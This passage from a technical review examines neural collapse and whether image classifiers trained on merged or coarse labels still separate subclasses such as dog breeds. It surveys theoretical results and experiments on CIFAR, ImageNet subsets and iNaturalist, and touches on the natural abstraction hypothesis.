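(1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W hᵢ + b − yᵢ‖² + (λ_W/2) ‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ‖² + (λ_b/2) ‖b‖²

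For image i of N, hᵢ is the representation and yᵢ lists the target scores for its label. W holds the final layer's weights, b holds a constant for each class, and the λ terms penalise large values.

The proof that same-label images collapse is short. If we replace the representations of all images that share a label with their average, the squared error can't rise, because the error of an average is never more than the average error. The penalty on length falls unless the representations were already identical, so the best solution must give all those images the same representation.

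The separate-feature network described earlier, with beagles at (1, 0), poodles at (0, 1) and weights of (1, 1) for "dog", fails this test. The average of the two points, (0.5, 0.5), also gets a "dog" score of 1, but its squared length is 0.5 instead of 1, so the penalty alone rules the network out.

But the formula does not depend on the images, so it gives the same answer whether a label covers beagles and poodles, beagles and airplanes, or images picked at random. Yang and colleagues object that such a model can't capture any effect of the images on the representations. A real network uses the same weights for every image, so it can't set each representation independently. To merge beagles with airplanes, its layers have to compute the same representation from very different pixels. Practitioners also normally penalise the weights, not the lengths of the representations.

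Massion and colleagues also consider target scores other than the usual ones and zeros. They prove that same-label images collapse under any encoding, but that other parts of neural collapse can fail. For example, rotating the target lists breaks the alignment between weights and class means. They conjecture that the optimal class means have the evenly spaced structure only when the targets do. If so, giving beagle and poodle similar targets would probably preserve some hierarchy between those two labels. If both breeds were labeled "dog", no choice of targets would preserve the distinction between them.

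Newer proofs include some of what this model omits. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the optimality claim to two common architectures. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, take the data into account and prove that training a three-layer network in infinitely small steps leads to within-class collapse with a small training error.

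### Whether ordinary training gets there

Training may stop well short of collapse, even if collapse is the best possible solution. Papyan and colleagues trained networks under conditions that favour collapse, with equal numbers of images per class, 300 or 350 passes through the data, and no data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips). *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) observes that standard training doesn't enforce collapse in practice, although collapse minimises the loss on balanced data.

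*The Sign Code* (2026) trained simple networks of many widths and depths for 80 passes over SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The ratio stayed above 1 in most of them, but by the paper's standard, meaningful collapse would require a ratio below 0.1.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) expected collapse to explain a quirk of classifier training, but found little sign of it. In one of their four tasks, which is close to the beagle problem, a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet learns to sort birds of many species into landbirds and waterbirds. The ratio fell in the first few passes through the training data and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of steps. It was within a factor of ten of the ratio on images held out of training. However, they measured 100,352 activations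 per image, which suggests that they used the last block before averaging over positions. The 2,048 averages that the final layer receives may have been more tightly grouped.

The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects the outcome. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained more than 3,900 networks and found that collapse in practice required weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. How the optimiser applies this penalty also mattered. Adam adds it to the gradient and then rescales the step for each weight, while AdamW shrinks the weights separately. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW doesn't produce neural collapse. When they gradually shifted the penalty from one method to the other, the collapse measures changed smoothly, but accuracy on new images hardly changed.

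However, whether subclasses merge depends mainly on within-class variation, which AdamW does not reliably preserve. With Papyan and colleagues' settings on pictures of clothing, the ratio measuring this variation ended at 0.20 for AdamW, compared with 0.05 for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 0.04 for Adam. But in the AdamW run whose weights lined up best with the class means, the ratio was 0.01, as low as for any optimiser. Even in that run the alignment failed, with an error of 0.49 compared with 0.13 for SGD.

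In another comparison, two networks differed only in momentum, which carries part of each weight change over to the next step. They reached almost identical training loss, but their collapse measures differed considerably. If a paper reports only loss and accuracy, readers therefore cannot tell how far its network has collapsed.

### Four clusters and two labels

Yang and colleagues proved that a network can separate groups that share a label. Each of their inputs is the mean of one of four clusters plus random noise. Clusters 1 and 2 are labeled +1, and clusters 3 and 4 are labeled −1. The four means have equal length and are at right angles to one another, so the mean of cluster 1 is no closer to that of cluster 2 than to that of cluster 3.

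The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z³/3 if z is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the output is linear in z. The network's answer f is the sum of all the neurons' outputs. Training starts from small random weights, changes only the hidden layer and stops after a set number of steps. The loss is −y·f/2, where y is the label, so unlike cross-entropy it never levels off.

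Under these conditions, two inputs from cluster 1 almost certainly end up much closer together in the hidden layer than an input from cluster 1 and one from cluster 2. The slope of z³/3 is z², so a neuron that already responds to a cluster's mean learns it faster, and small random differences between neurons grow. Because the means are at right angles, learning cluster 1 does not help with cluster 2, and the network has to learn both. The noise differs from input to input, so it influences the weights less than the means do.

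The proof requires far more numbers per input than most datasets have, because the number of inputs must be far below the cube root of their dimension. The paper's example of suitable values is about 83 inputs of a million numbers each, with 14 neurons. CIFAR has 60,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, and the cube root of 3,072 is about 15.

The clusters are also visible before training. In the million-number example, two inputs from the same cluster are about 1,400 apart, and two from different clusters are about 2,300 apart. According to the theorem, training on shared labels can make this contrast much stronger. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in real networks trained on merged CIFAR-10 classes, though not in VGG networks.

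When inputs with the same label are more similar, the result can be the opposite. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, assume that any two inputs with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have a negative one. Their network also has one hidden layer, but its neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. They prove that, with small starting weights and no weight decay, the representations of all inputs with the same label eventually point in the same direction.

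The representations can still differ in length. If beagles' representations were consistently longer than poodles', their lengths would carry some information about breed, but Nguyen and Kornblith's clustering would miss it because they first divide each representation by its length.

### When the subclasses share a feature

Hong and colleagues (2024) analyse subclasses that share features, as beagles and poodles do. Their artificial images consist of patches. In a picture of a dog, some patches contain a feature that all dogs share, about as many contain a feature found only in that breed, and the rest are noise. All features are equally strong and orthogonal.

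Before training, a small group of neurons happens to respond to each feature, and these groups are about equally strong. Suppose there are k equally common dog breeds and the only labels are the two superclasses. The feature shared by all dogs then appears k times as often as a single breed's own feature, so the neurons' response to it grows about k times as fast. Once the network gives the right answers with confidence, the cross-entropy loss levels off, so growth slows for every feature. By then, the response to a breed's feature is only about 1/k of the response to the shared one.

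Hong and colleagues prove that a network trained on the coarse labels makes few errors on ordinary images but keeps making errors at a substantial rate on hard images, however long it trains within practical limits. In the hard images, noise replaces the shared feature and a few patches contain misleading patterns. A network trained on the breed labels makes few errors on either kind. The proof assumes that there are many breeds, though not an extreme number, and that every training image contains the shared feature. The researchers say that this exaggerates the effect.

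A breed probe might still work on a network that responds only weakly to the differences between breeds, particularly if there is little noise, because a probe can give large weights to small activations. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it is about wrong answers on hard images. Clustering would be more likely to miss the breeds.

| Theorem | What inputs with one label share | Loss | Result |
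|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Nothing, for inputs from different clusters | Never levels off; training stops after a set number of steps | Clusters stay apart |
| Min and colleagues | Every pair has a positive inner product | Levels off; training continues indefinitely | One direction per label |
| Hong and colleagues | One feature in every image, plus one for each subclass | Levels off; training can be very long | Very weak response to subclass features |

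Yang's and Hong's theorems can both be true because they describe different kinds of superclass. Yang's clusters are dissimilar things under a single label, like airplanes and dogs, while Hong's subclasses are similar, like beagles and poodles.

### Growth rates of frequent and rare features

A simplified calculation, which is not taken from either paper, can produce both outcomes. Let a be the strength of a network's response to some feature, and p the fraction of a class's images that contain it. Assume that the response grows as

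da/dt = p · a²

The square corresponds to the slope of Yang's cubic neurons. If the response starts at a₀, the solution is

a = a₀ / (1 − p · a₀ · t)

The response barely changes for a long time, then rises sharply as t approaches 1/(p · a₀). For example, if a label covers five equally common breeds, p is 1 for the feature all dogs share and 0.2 for a feature of one breed. We set a₀ to 0.01 in this example.

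| Time | Shared feature (p = 1) | Breed feature (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 90 | 0.100 | 0.012 |
| 99 | 1.000 | 0.012 |

When the shared feature grows sharply, at time 100, the breed feature has reached only a₀/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25 times its starting value. The network then recognises every dog and the loss is close to zero, so the breed feature almost stops growing. The gap between the two features would be smaller with Hong's ReLU neurons, about a factor of five instead of 80, because their growth doesn't speed up in this way.

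If the shared feature is removed, each breed's feature still has p = 0.2, but nothing else lowers the loss first. All five features keep growing and reach 1 at time 495. The network takes about five times as long to learn the label, and by the end it has a separate feature for each breed.

A shared feature may also be hidden in some pictures. If it is visible in 90% of them, it takes off at about time 111, and the loss remains high on the other 10%. A breed's feature can then grow only from that breed's share of the 10%, which is 2% of all dog pictures, and it needs roughly another 3,900 units of time to take off. Hong and colleagues warn that with a finite dataset, a network may overfit in some other way before it learns such rare features. In this simplified setting, whether a network learns to distinguish breeds depends as much on the length of training and how often the shared feature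 is hidden as on the labels.

### Broad distinctions before narrow ones

Differences in growth rate can also produce a hierarchy. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, study a linear network with one hidden layer. The network takes an item as input and learns to predict the item's properties, without being given category labels.

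A version of their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

A singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into independent patterns, such as the contrast between animals and plants. Each pattern has a singular value s that measures its strength, which can be found here by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties and shares two of them with its closest relative and one with each of the other two items. So s² is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 for what all four items have in common, 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for the contrast between animals and plants, and 3 − 2 = 1 for the contrast between canary and salmon.

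Saxe and colleagues solve the learning process exactly for small starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. If a pattern's strength in the network starts at a₀, it follows

a(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where τ sets the unit of time. The network learns the pattern almost completely in a time of about (τ/s) · ln(s/a₀), so strong patterns come first. In a network without a hidden layer the time is τ · ln(s/a₀), which hardly depends on s. With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the times are:

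| Pattern | s | With a hidden layer | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Saxe and colleagues call this order progressive differentiation. The hidden layer first separates animals from plants, and later separates the two animals from each other. At time 2 in the example, the canary is 0.83 from the oak and 0.32 from the salmon, a ratio of 2.6. By the end of training, the distances are 1.65 and 1.41, and the ratio has dropped to 1.2. The hierarchy is much clearer partway through training than at the end. At time 2 the network also scores the salmon almost as high for flying (0.30) as the canary (0.35), because it has learned little more than that both are animals.

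The theory also describes when a network discovers a category at all. Take a large table with N_o items and N_f properties, in which K_o items form a hidden category and tend to share K_f properties. An item in the category has each of those properties with probability p, and every other entry in the table is present with a lower probability q. The network learns the category only if

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

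is greater than 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, p = 1 and q = 0.5, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26 and passes. One of 30 items and 30 properties scores 0.71, and the network misses it.

The theory's predictions change considerably for an image classifier, because it learns labels instead of lists of properties. If the only targets are "animal" and "plant", the contrast between canary and salmon has a singular value of zero, so training never strengthens it. Without a nonlinear activation function, such a network also wouldn't strengthen the difference between Yang's first two clusters, even though they are at right angles, because every neuron's weights move along the same combined direction and no neuron specialises in one cluster.

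If each of the four items has its own label, all four singular values are 1 and the network learns every distinction at the same time. The standard ImageNet labels are like this, since they include dog breeds but not dogs in general. If a network trained on them learns broad distinctions before narrow ones, that order must come from similarities between the photographs, which Saxe and colleagues exclude by assuming uncorrelated inputs. If the inputs are instead the visible properties and the outputs are the four labels, the table is transposed and its singular values are still 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1. Saxe and colleagues' exact solution no longer holds, but the contrast between animals and plants still grows faster at first than the contrast between canary and salmon.

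## Experiments that merge classes under one label

The theories suggest that when classes share a label, a network should still represent dissimilar ones differently but tend to represent similar ones alike. Researchers can test this by merging some classes in a finely labeled dataset, training a network on the merged labels, and checking whether its representations still distinguish the original classes. They use the original labels only to score the result.

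### Ten classes, five labels

Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on the five labels for about 350 passes through the data, enough to label every training image correctly. By the usual measures, the outputs of its penultimate layer collapsed into five groups.

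They then calculated the average squared distance between representations within each original class and between every two original classes. Full collapse would put airplanes as close to dogs as to other airplanes. Images of the same original class moved closer together early in training, and the two classes in each pair moved closer to each other only later. At the end of training, airplanes were still closer to one another than to dogs.

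To test whether the network still distinguished the original classes, Yang and colleagues made a t-SNE map of each merged pair and used k-means to split it into two clusters. They then trained a linear probe on the penultimate layer to predict the ten resulting clusters and tested it on new photographs. The probe identified the correct original class more than 93% of the time, about as often as a probe trained on the true labels or a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes from the start. When they extended training to 1,000 passes, airplanes and dogs still formed separate clusters on the map.

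Yang and colleagues set k-means to find two clusters in each pair. Since clusters have no names, they tried every way of matching them to the original classes and reported the best result. This matching gave them little advantage. If k-means had split every pair at random, choosing the best match would have raised the score from 50% to only about 51%, even if the network always identified the correct pair. Knowing the number of clusters was a bigger advantage, because someone with only the merged labels would have had to work it out.

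The t-SNE step is a more serious concern, because t-SNE can turn a tiny gap into a wide one. But the probe worked on the layer itself, and its linear boundary also separated the classes in new photographs. The gap between the classes is therefore real, though the 93% doesn't measure its width.

The choice of pairs also made the task easier. Four of the five pairs join an animal with a vehicle, and the fifth joins a bird with a horse. Telling a deer from a truck is one of the broadest distinctions in CIFAR-10, so the result is strong evidence that a network can keep unrelated things apart under one label. It is only weak evidence that a network can do the same with similar things, such as beagles and poodles.

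### When the subclasses look alike

In a harder test, Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, each of which covers five related classes. The classes within a superclass separated only partially. On the t-SNE map of "vehicles 1", bicycles and motorcycles were mixed, while buses, pickup trucks and trains stood apart from them. Among the invertebrates, crabs and lobsters were mixed, and the other three classes were easier to tell apart. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes into 20 superclasses at random, the maps showed much clearer clusters.

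They also tried this with artificial data, which let them control how similar the subclasses were. They generated points in eight clusters, merged the clusters in pairs, and trained a small network on the merged labels. For each pair, they divided the average squared distance between points from different subclasses by the average for points from the same subclass, so a ratio of 1 means the subclasses are indistinguishable. The ratio was higher when the two cluster centres were farther apart.

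That agrees with the results on CIFAR-100, but the inputs alone would produce part of the same pattern. If each coordinate has variance 1 within a cluster and the cluster centres have variance τ² around a shared point, the ratio in the inputs is 1 + τ². A network that only preserved the distances between inputs would therefore also show a higher ratio for less similar subclasses.

The t-SNE maps may understate how much a network retains about similar subclasses. *Grafit* (Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) trained a ResNet-50 with ordinary cross-entropy on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, and another on 127 coarse ImageNet labels taken from WordNet. It then predicted the fine labels with a nearest-neighbour classifier. For each new photograph, the classifier finds the 10 to 30 training photographs with the most similar representations and takes a vote among their fine labels, giving closer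 photographs more weight. Like a probe, it uses fine labels only after the network has been trained.

| Fine-label accuracy after training on coarse labels | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct coarse label, then a random guess | 20.0% | 12.7% |
| Cross-entropy, earlier baseline | 54.2% | 48.1% |
| Cross-entropy, Touvron and colleagues' version | 71.8% | 54.7% |

The accuracies are far above guessing, even though these superclasses group similar things. A network with random weights would probably also score somewhat above guessing. The training recipe matters a great deal too, as the two cross-entropy rows show. Touvron and colleagues trained for 600 passes with heavy data augmentation and a gradually falling learning rate, and they credit these kinds of improvements for their strong baseline. On CIFAR-100, the recipe raised accuracy by 17.6 points without any change to the labels.

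They also ranked all training photographs by their similarity to a new one and calculated the mean average precision, which reaches 100% only if every photograph of the right subclass ranks above all the others. The same two networks scored just 42.5% on CIFAR-100 and 22.7% on ImageNet. A photograph's closest neighbours therefore often share its subclass, while the rest of that subclass is scattered among other images. A clustering method would have trouble finding such a subclass, even though a classifier trained with labels could recognise many of its members.

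### Shuffling the hierarchy

Nguyen and Kornblith ran a larger, more controlled test with BREEDS. They trained networks on three of its tasks for 400 passes, using only the superclass labels, and clustered the validation photographs within each superclass. The tasks were Living-17, Non-living-26 and Entity-13, which they cut to four subclasses per superclass to match the other two.

The clusters matched the true subclasses poorly. Adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is zero for random clusters, stayed low but above zero throughout the networks. At VGG-16's penultimate layer, purity was 0.36 to 0.38, only slightly better than the average of about 0.31 for four random groups of 50 photographs. This chance level is above the minimum of 0.25 because ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, or 200 per superclass.

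Nguyen and Kornblith then reassigned the subclasses of Entity-13 to superclasses at random, keeping four in each, so a single label might cover a fruit, a bus, a lizard and a coat. AMI rose substantially in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with the largest gains near the end of each network, and they found the same with a shuffled version of Living-17. They suggest that when subclasses have little in common, the simplest way to predict the label may be to learn separate features for each, which fits the theorems for subclasses without shared features.

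Some of the rise occurs simply because a fruit and a bus are easier to tell apart than two kinds of fruit in any representation, including the pixels. Clustering the same shuffled groups in a random-weight network would show how much of the gain could come from the photographs alone. The large gains in the last layers suggest that training contributed too, because pixel differences should already help in the first layers.

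Shuffling also made the labels harder to learn. ResNet-50's accuracy on the superclasses fell from 92.2% to 88.3%, and VGG-16's from 86.3% to 76.5%. When a group has shared features, recognising it by those is apparently easier than recognising it by four separate sets of features.

When Nguyen and Kornblith trained ResNet-50 on Living-17 with squared error instead of cross-entropy loss, AMI was similar in most of the network but dropped in the last few layers. They suspect that squared error makes these layers fit the training labels too closely. A researcher who examined only the penultimate layer could overestimate how much the loss affects the network's representations as a whole.

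### The disagreement over VGG

Yang and colleagues found one clear exception to their results, which they could not explain. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two other networks, DenseNet-121 behaved like ResNet-18, but a VGG network didn't. In VGG, airplanes were about as close to dogs as to other airplanes after only 20 passes, and they stayed that way until the end of training.

Nguyen and Kornblith's VGG-16, by contrast, separated unrelated subclasses fairly well. On the shuffled version of Entity-13, AMI peaked at the first of the three fully connected layers that follow the convolutions. In the last of the three, AMI kept rising until the end of training, while most of the network had settled after the first quarter. This is evidence against late training erasing the subclasses, which should have lowered AMI in those layers.

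The two groups measured different things. Yang and colleagues judged VGG from coloured tables of average distances, on a scale that also covered the much larger distances between labels. Two classes can look merged on that scale even when the gap between them is wide enough, relative to their own spread, for Ward linkage to separate them. The probe that gave 93% on ResNet-18 might also have separated the classes in VGG, but the paper shows only distance tables for VGG.

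The choice of layer may matter as well. Yang and colleagues looked at the last layer before the class scores, whereas Nguyen and Kornblith's peak came at an earlier layer. The datasets also differed (tiny CIFAR images versus full-sized ImageNet photographs). Running both measurements on the same VGG network would be a simple way to settle the matter. Until then, Yang and colleagues' result suggests that VGG's subclasses are very close together, but does not prove that they have merged.

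Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations using the other images processed at the same time, doesn't seem to be necessary for separating the shuffled subclasses, since Nguyen and Kornblith's original VGG-16 separated them without it. Adding it improved clustering in the middle layers and made AMI peak in an earlier layer, but didn't change the peak value. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations within a single image, had a similar but smaller effect.

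They also trained ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them. Its highest AMI was below ResNet-50's on both versions of Entity-13, and below VGG-16's on the shuffled version. That could reflect the architecture, but ViT-B was also worse at the task it was trained for:

| Accuracy on superclasses | Entity-13 | Entity-13, shuffled |
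|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 88.3% |
| VGG-16 | 86.3% | 76.5% |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 86.6% | 78.1% |
| VGG-16 with layer normalisation | 77.2% | 73.6% |
| ViT-B | 81.3% | 72.6% |

Nguyen and Kornblith describe vision transformers as less clusterable than ResNets with similar performance, but here ViT-B trailed ResNet-50 by 11 points on the natural labels and 16 on the shuffled ones. The training set had only about 68,000 photographs, very few for a vision transformer. Comparing ViT-B with VGG-16 on the shuffled labels is fairer because they were only four points apart, and ViT-B still came out behind.

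### Subclasses and accuracy

Whatever makes a network perform poorly may also make it separate subclasses poorly. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer tested this connection in *Intraclass clustering* by training more than 500 networks while varying eight settings, including the learning rate, the optimiser, data augmentation and the network's width and depth. Nearly all the networks labelled the training images correctly, but their accuracy on new images varied widely.

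For networks trained on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, one of their measures asks how well a single neuron picks out a subclass:

selectivity = (μ_s − μ_r) / (σ_s + σ_r)

Here μ_s and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's response to the subclass, and μ_r and σ_r are the same for the rest of its superclass. If a neuron averages 2 for rockets and 0 for the other vehicles, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both, its selectivity is 2. For each subclass, they averaged the selectivity of the 30 most selective neurons, and then took the median over all subclasses. A second measure applies the silhouette score to each subclass in a layer. Two other measures need no fine labels, because they only compare how much the responses vary within a class with how much they vary over the whole dataset.

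Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer ranked the networks by each of these measures and by accuracy, then calculated Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair. They averaged the coefficient over changes to one setting at a time. The four measures scored between 0.70 and 0.73, which means that the network with more separation within classes was also more accurate in about 86% of pairs. Measures of sharpness, which track how much small changes to a network's weights worsen its performance, had done best in an earlier large comparison but scored between 0.37 and 0.47 here.

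This is good evidence that separating subclasses is correlated with generalising well, but not that one causes the other. Data augmentation, for example, raised both in every comparison, but it could have raised each independently. Carbonnelle (2022) acknowledges in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* that the case for causation still depends on correlations and informal arguments.

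The thesis adds a measure that uses only the network's outputs. It blends two photographs from the same superclass in varying proportions and records how far the predicted probability of the superclass drops. A larger drop for photographs from different subclasses than for photographs from the same subclass suggests that the network treats the subclasses as separate groups. This measure scored only 0.48, so a network's outputs seem to reveal less about its subclasses than its neurons do.

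All four internal measures tended to rise with depth, but the two based on variance fell sharply at the penultimate layer, while the two that compare subclasses within a superclass didn't. One would expect this if the layer pulls images with the same label close together but leaves their arrangement within the group largely intact. It also fits the result from Yang and colleagues' ResNet-18, where a probe could still separate classes whose representations had nearly collapsed.

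Some subclasses stand out much more than others. In one accurate network, Carbonnelle found that the most selective neuron responded to rockets, which share the label "vehicles 2" with streetcars, tanks, tractors and lawn-mowers. During training, its responses to rockets moved away from its responses to the other vehicles. A neuron for the median subclass, ray (the fish), showed the same pattern less clearly, and very few subclasses scored close to the rocket. The rocket's high score is to be expected, since it lacks the wheels or tracks that the other vehicles have.

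Carbonnelle then looked for a mechanism in small networks trained on artificial clusters and on handwritten digits merged into two classes. Within a class, each neuron came to respond more strongly to the clusters that already activated it most, and more weakly to the others. Some neurons eventually separated two clusters with the same label more strongly than clusters with different labels. This resembles the process in Yang and colleagues' proof, where small random differences between neurons grow until the neurons specialise.

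### Whether separate runs find the same groups

Nguyen and Kornblith's three training runs from different starting weights had nearly identical AMI scores but grouped different images together. With shuffled labels, however, the clusters agreed well between runs in the last few layers, where AMI was high.

High agreement there is partly automatic, since two clusterings that both match the true subclasses must also match each other. The low agreement on the natural superclasses is more informative. If the networks had found a consistent grouping that ImageNet doesn't name, such as close-ups and distant views, AMI would have been low but agreement between runs would have been high. In most layers, both were low. For VGG-16 on the natural labels, agreement was often highest in the first convolutional layer, probably because that layer is still close to the pixels, which are the same in every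 run.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that many kinds of learner will converge on the same concepts because those concepts summarise what is useful for predicting the world. If it is true, people can expect AI systems to contain familiar concepts such as "tree", which would make the systems easier to understand. But if three copies of the same network divide "boat" differently after training on the same photographs, it seems optimistic to expect a network's concepts to match a person's.

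Defenders of the hypothesis reply to this kind of evidence that a learner's abstractions depend on its data and on what it needs to know. Wentworth points out that people who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but they recognise it as a distinct thing once they encounter it. Some add that different learners may pick up different parts of the same abstraction. Others support a weaker version of it, in which there is a limited set of useful concepts and each learner ends up with some of them.

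All three runs used the same photographs, so differences in data can't explain Nguyen and Kornblith's result. A better explanation is that the hypothesis is about systems that predict a great deal, and a network with 13 labels has to predict very little. It can label boats without dividing them into types if they share enough visible features, but it does need separate features for a fruit and a bus, and the runs agreed on such groups. The idea that learners may each find a different part of an abstraction is less satisfying, because it could explain almost any disagreement.

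The measurement also exaggerates the disagreement. Ward linkage has to return the requested number of clusters even if a layer's representations form one continuous cloud. A slight change in the cloud can move many images from one cluster to another, so two layers with very similar distances between images could still produce quite different clusters. Comparing the distances directly, as representational similarity analysis does, would be a fairer test. The low agreement is therefore a reason to doubt that networks trained on broad labels converge on the same subclasses, but we can infer little from it about whether they converge on concepts that their task requires.

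### Training methods that keep subclasses

A different loss might preserve similar subclasses better than ordinary training does. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, used one that let the network learn its own subclasses. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two, one containing airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer, and the other dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Their ResNet had ten outputs, five for each merged class. During training, they added up the five probabilities for each merged class and compared only the totals with the label.

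The extra outputs weren't enough by themselves. After choosing the best match between outputs and original classes, Müller and colleagues measured an accuracy of 39.3% on the ten classes, where a network that knew the merged class and guessed the rest would get 20%. The loss gave the network no reason to use all of its outputs, and some of them fell out of use. To prevent this, they added a second loss that pushes the scores of different images apart. If vᵢ is the list of ten scores for image i, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the added loss for a batch of n images is, apart from constants,

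(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · vⱼ / T)

where T controls how strongly similar pairs count. The loss is smaller when different images have dissimilar scores, so the network spreads the images over its outputs.

With this addition, accuracy on the ten classes rose to 64.6%, while accuracy on the two merged classes stayed at 94.2%. Most of the remaining errors were confusions among cats, birds and deer, the three animals that shared a label. The researchers had again supplied the right number of subclasses. Results varied between runs, and the best of three reached 70.2%.

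These figures are well below Yang and colleagues' 93%, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable because Müller and colleagues read the subclasses from the network's outputs, and each of their labels covered five classes instead of two. The penultimate layer may have held more information about the subclasses than the outputs did. In a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, Müller and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of a horse's head in the penultimate layer were other horses' heads, whereas those in the class scores were mostly other views of horses.

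Müller and colleagues wanted the subclasses for distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the probabilities of a larger one. With only two classes, those probabilities contain little information, and invented subclasses add more. A small AlexNet trained on the two merged labels was 89.1% accurate. Ordinary distillation added 1.0 point, and distillation with the subclasses added 2.3, about as much as training the small network on all ten true labels. The small network could also sort images into the ten classes with 68.3% accuracy. *On the Efficiency of Subclass Knowledge Distillation in Classification Tasks* (2021) also reports that a small network performs better when it learns from a larger one's subclass probabilities.

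Grafit differs in that it also rewards the network for recognising individual photographs. Touvron and colleagues combine two losses. One brings together the representations of photographs that share a coarse label. The other trains the network to predict the representation of one altered version of a photograph, such as a crop, from that of another. This second loss uses no labels, so it can strengthen features that distinguish one photograph of a dog from another. Some of these features, such as coat texture, also help to distinguish beagles from poodles.

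Grafit raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on the fine labels from 71.8% to 77.7% for CIFAR-100 and from 54.7% to 69.1% for ImageNet. Mean average precision on ImageNet rose from 22.7% to 42.9%, so each subclass was also less scattered. The full version of Grafit adds layers, but a version with fewer parameters matched its 69.1% on ImageNet and reached 75.6% on CIFAR-100, so the added layers can't account for most of the gain.

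Even so, Grafit can't make up for very broad labels. Touvron and colleagues trained it on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of photographs of living things with a label at every level of the biological classification, and tested how well it could identify the 8,142 species:

| Labels used in training | Number of labels | Accuracy on species |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.9% |
| Kingdom | 6 | 20.4% |
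| Class | 57 | 30.8% |
| Order | 272 | 42.7% |
| Family | 1,118 | 51.2% |
| Genus | 4,401 | 61.9% |
| Species | 8,142 | 67.7% |

Training with kingdom labels worked only slightly better than training without labels. The broader the labels, the more the network had to rely on differences between individual photographs, and many of those differences are unrelated to species.

More recent work also tries to keep fine distinctions when only coarse labels are available for training. *Twofold Debiasing Enhances Fine-Grained Learning with Coarse Labels* (2025) trains a network on coarse labels alone, then provides a few labelled examples of some subclasses and tests how well it sorts new images among them. This is easier than clustering, because a few labelled images of beagles and poodles can show which differences between their representations distinguish the breeds.

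## Experiments that change the label set

Labels can affect which distinctions a network keeps, and may also affect how it arranges the categories it can tell apart, such as whether it places beagles nearer to wolves than to sofas. To study this, researchers train the same architecture on the same photographs several times, changing only the labels. Consistent differences between the trained networks must then come from the labels.

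### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner trained hundreds of networks in this way. They made the labels with the median splits described earlier, along the main directions of another network's representations. Each split gives every photograph a 0 or a 1, and these digits form a binary number that serves as the label. With three splits, a photograph that is above the median on the first and third directions and below it on the second gets 101, which is class 5 of the eight classes numbered 0 to 7.

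Most of the labels came from AlexNet or CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP's first direction separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and its second separates big cats from fruit on branches. With three splits, the CLIP classes contain 94,073 to 221,129 photographs each. Because the splits apply to individual photographs, two pictures of beagles can end up in different classes.

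Mehta and Bonner then trained a convolutional network similar to AlexNet on each set of labels, starting from random weights and using about a million photographs. For comparison, they trained the same design on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. Only the size of the final layer differed, and they did each training run from three starting points.

Mehta and Bonner used representational similarity analysis to compare the networks' distances between images with three datasets. The first was brain scans of eight people looking at 907 photographs, and the second was recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques looking at 5,000. The third was 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people, who each saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. Earlier researchers had condensed these judgments into 66 numbers for each of 1,854 object concepts. Mehta and Bonner chose the best layer of each network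 using separate images or concepts, so that the choice couldn't inflate the final score.

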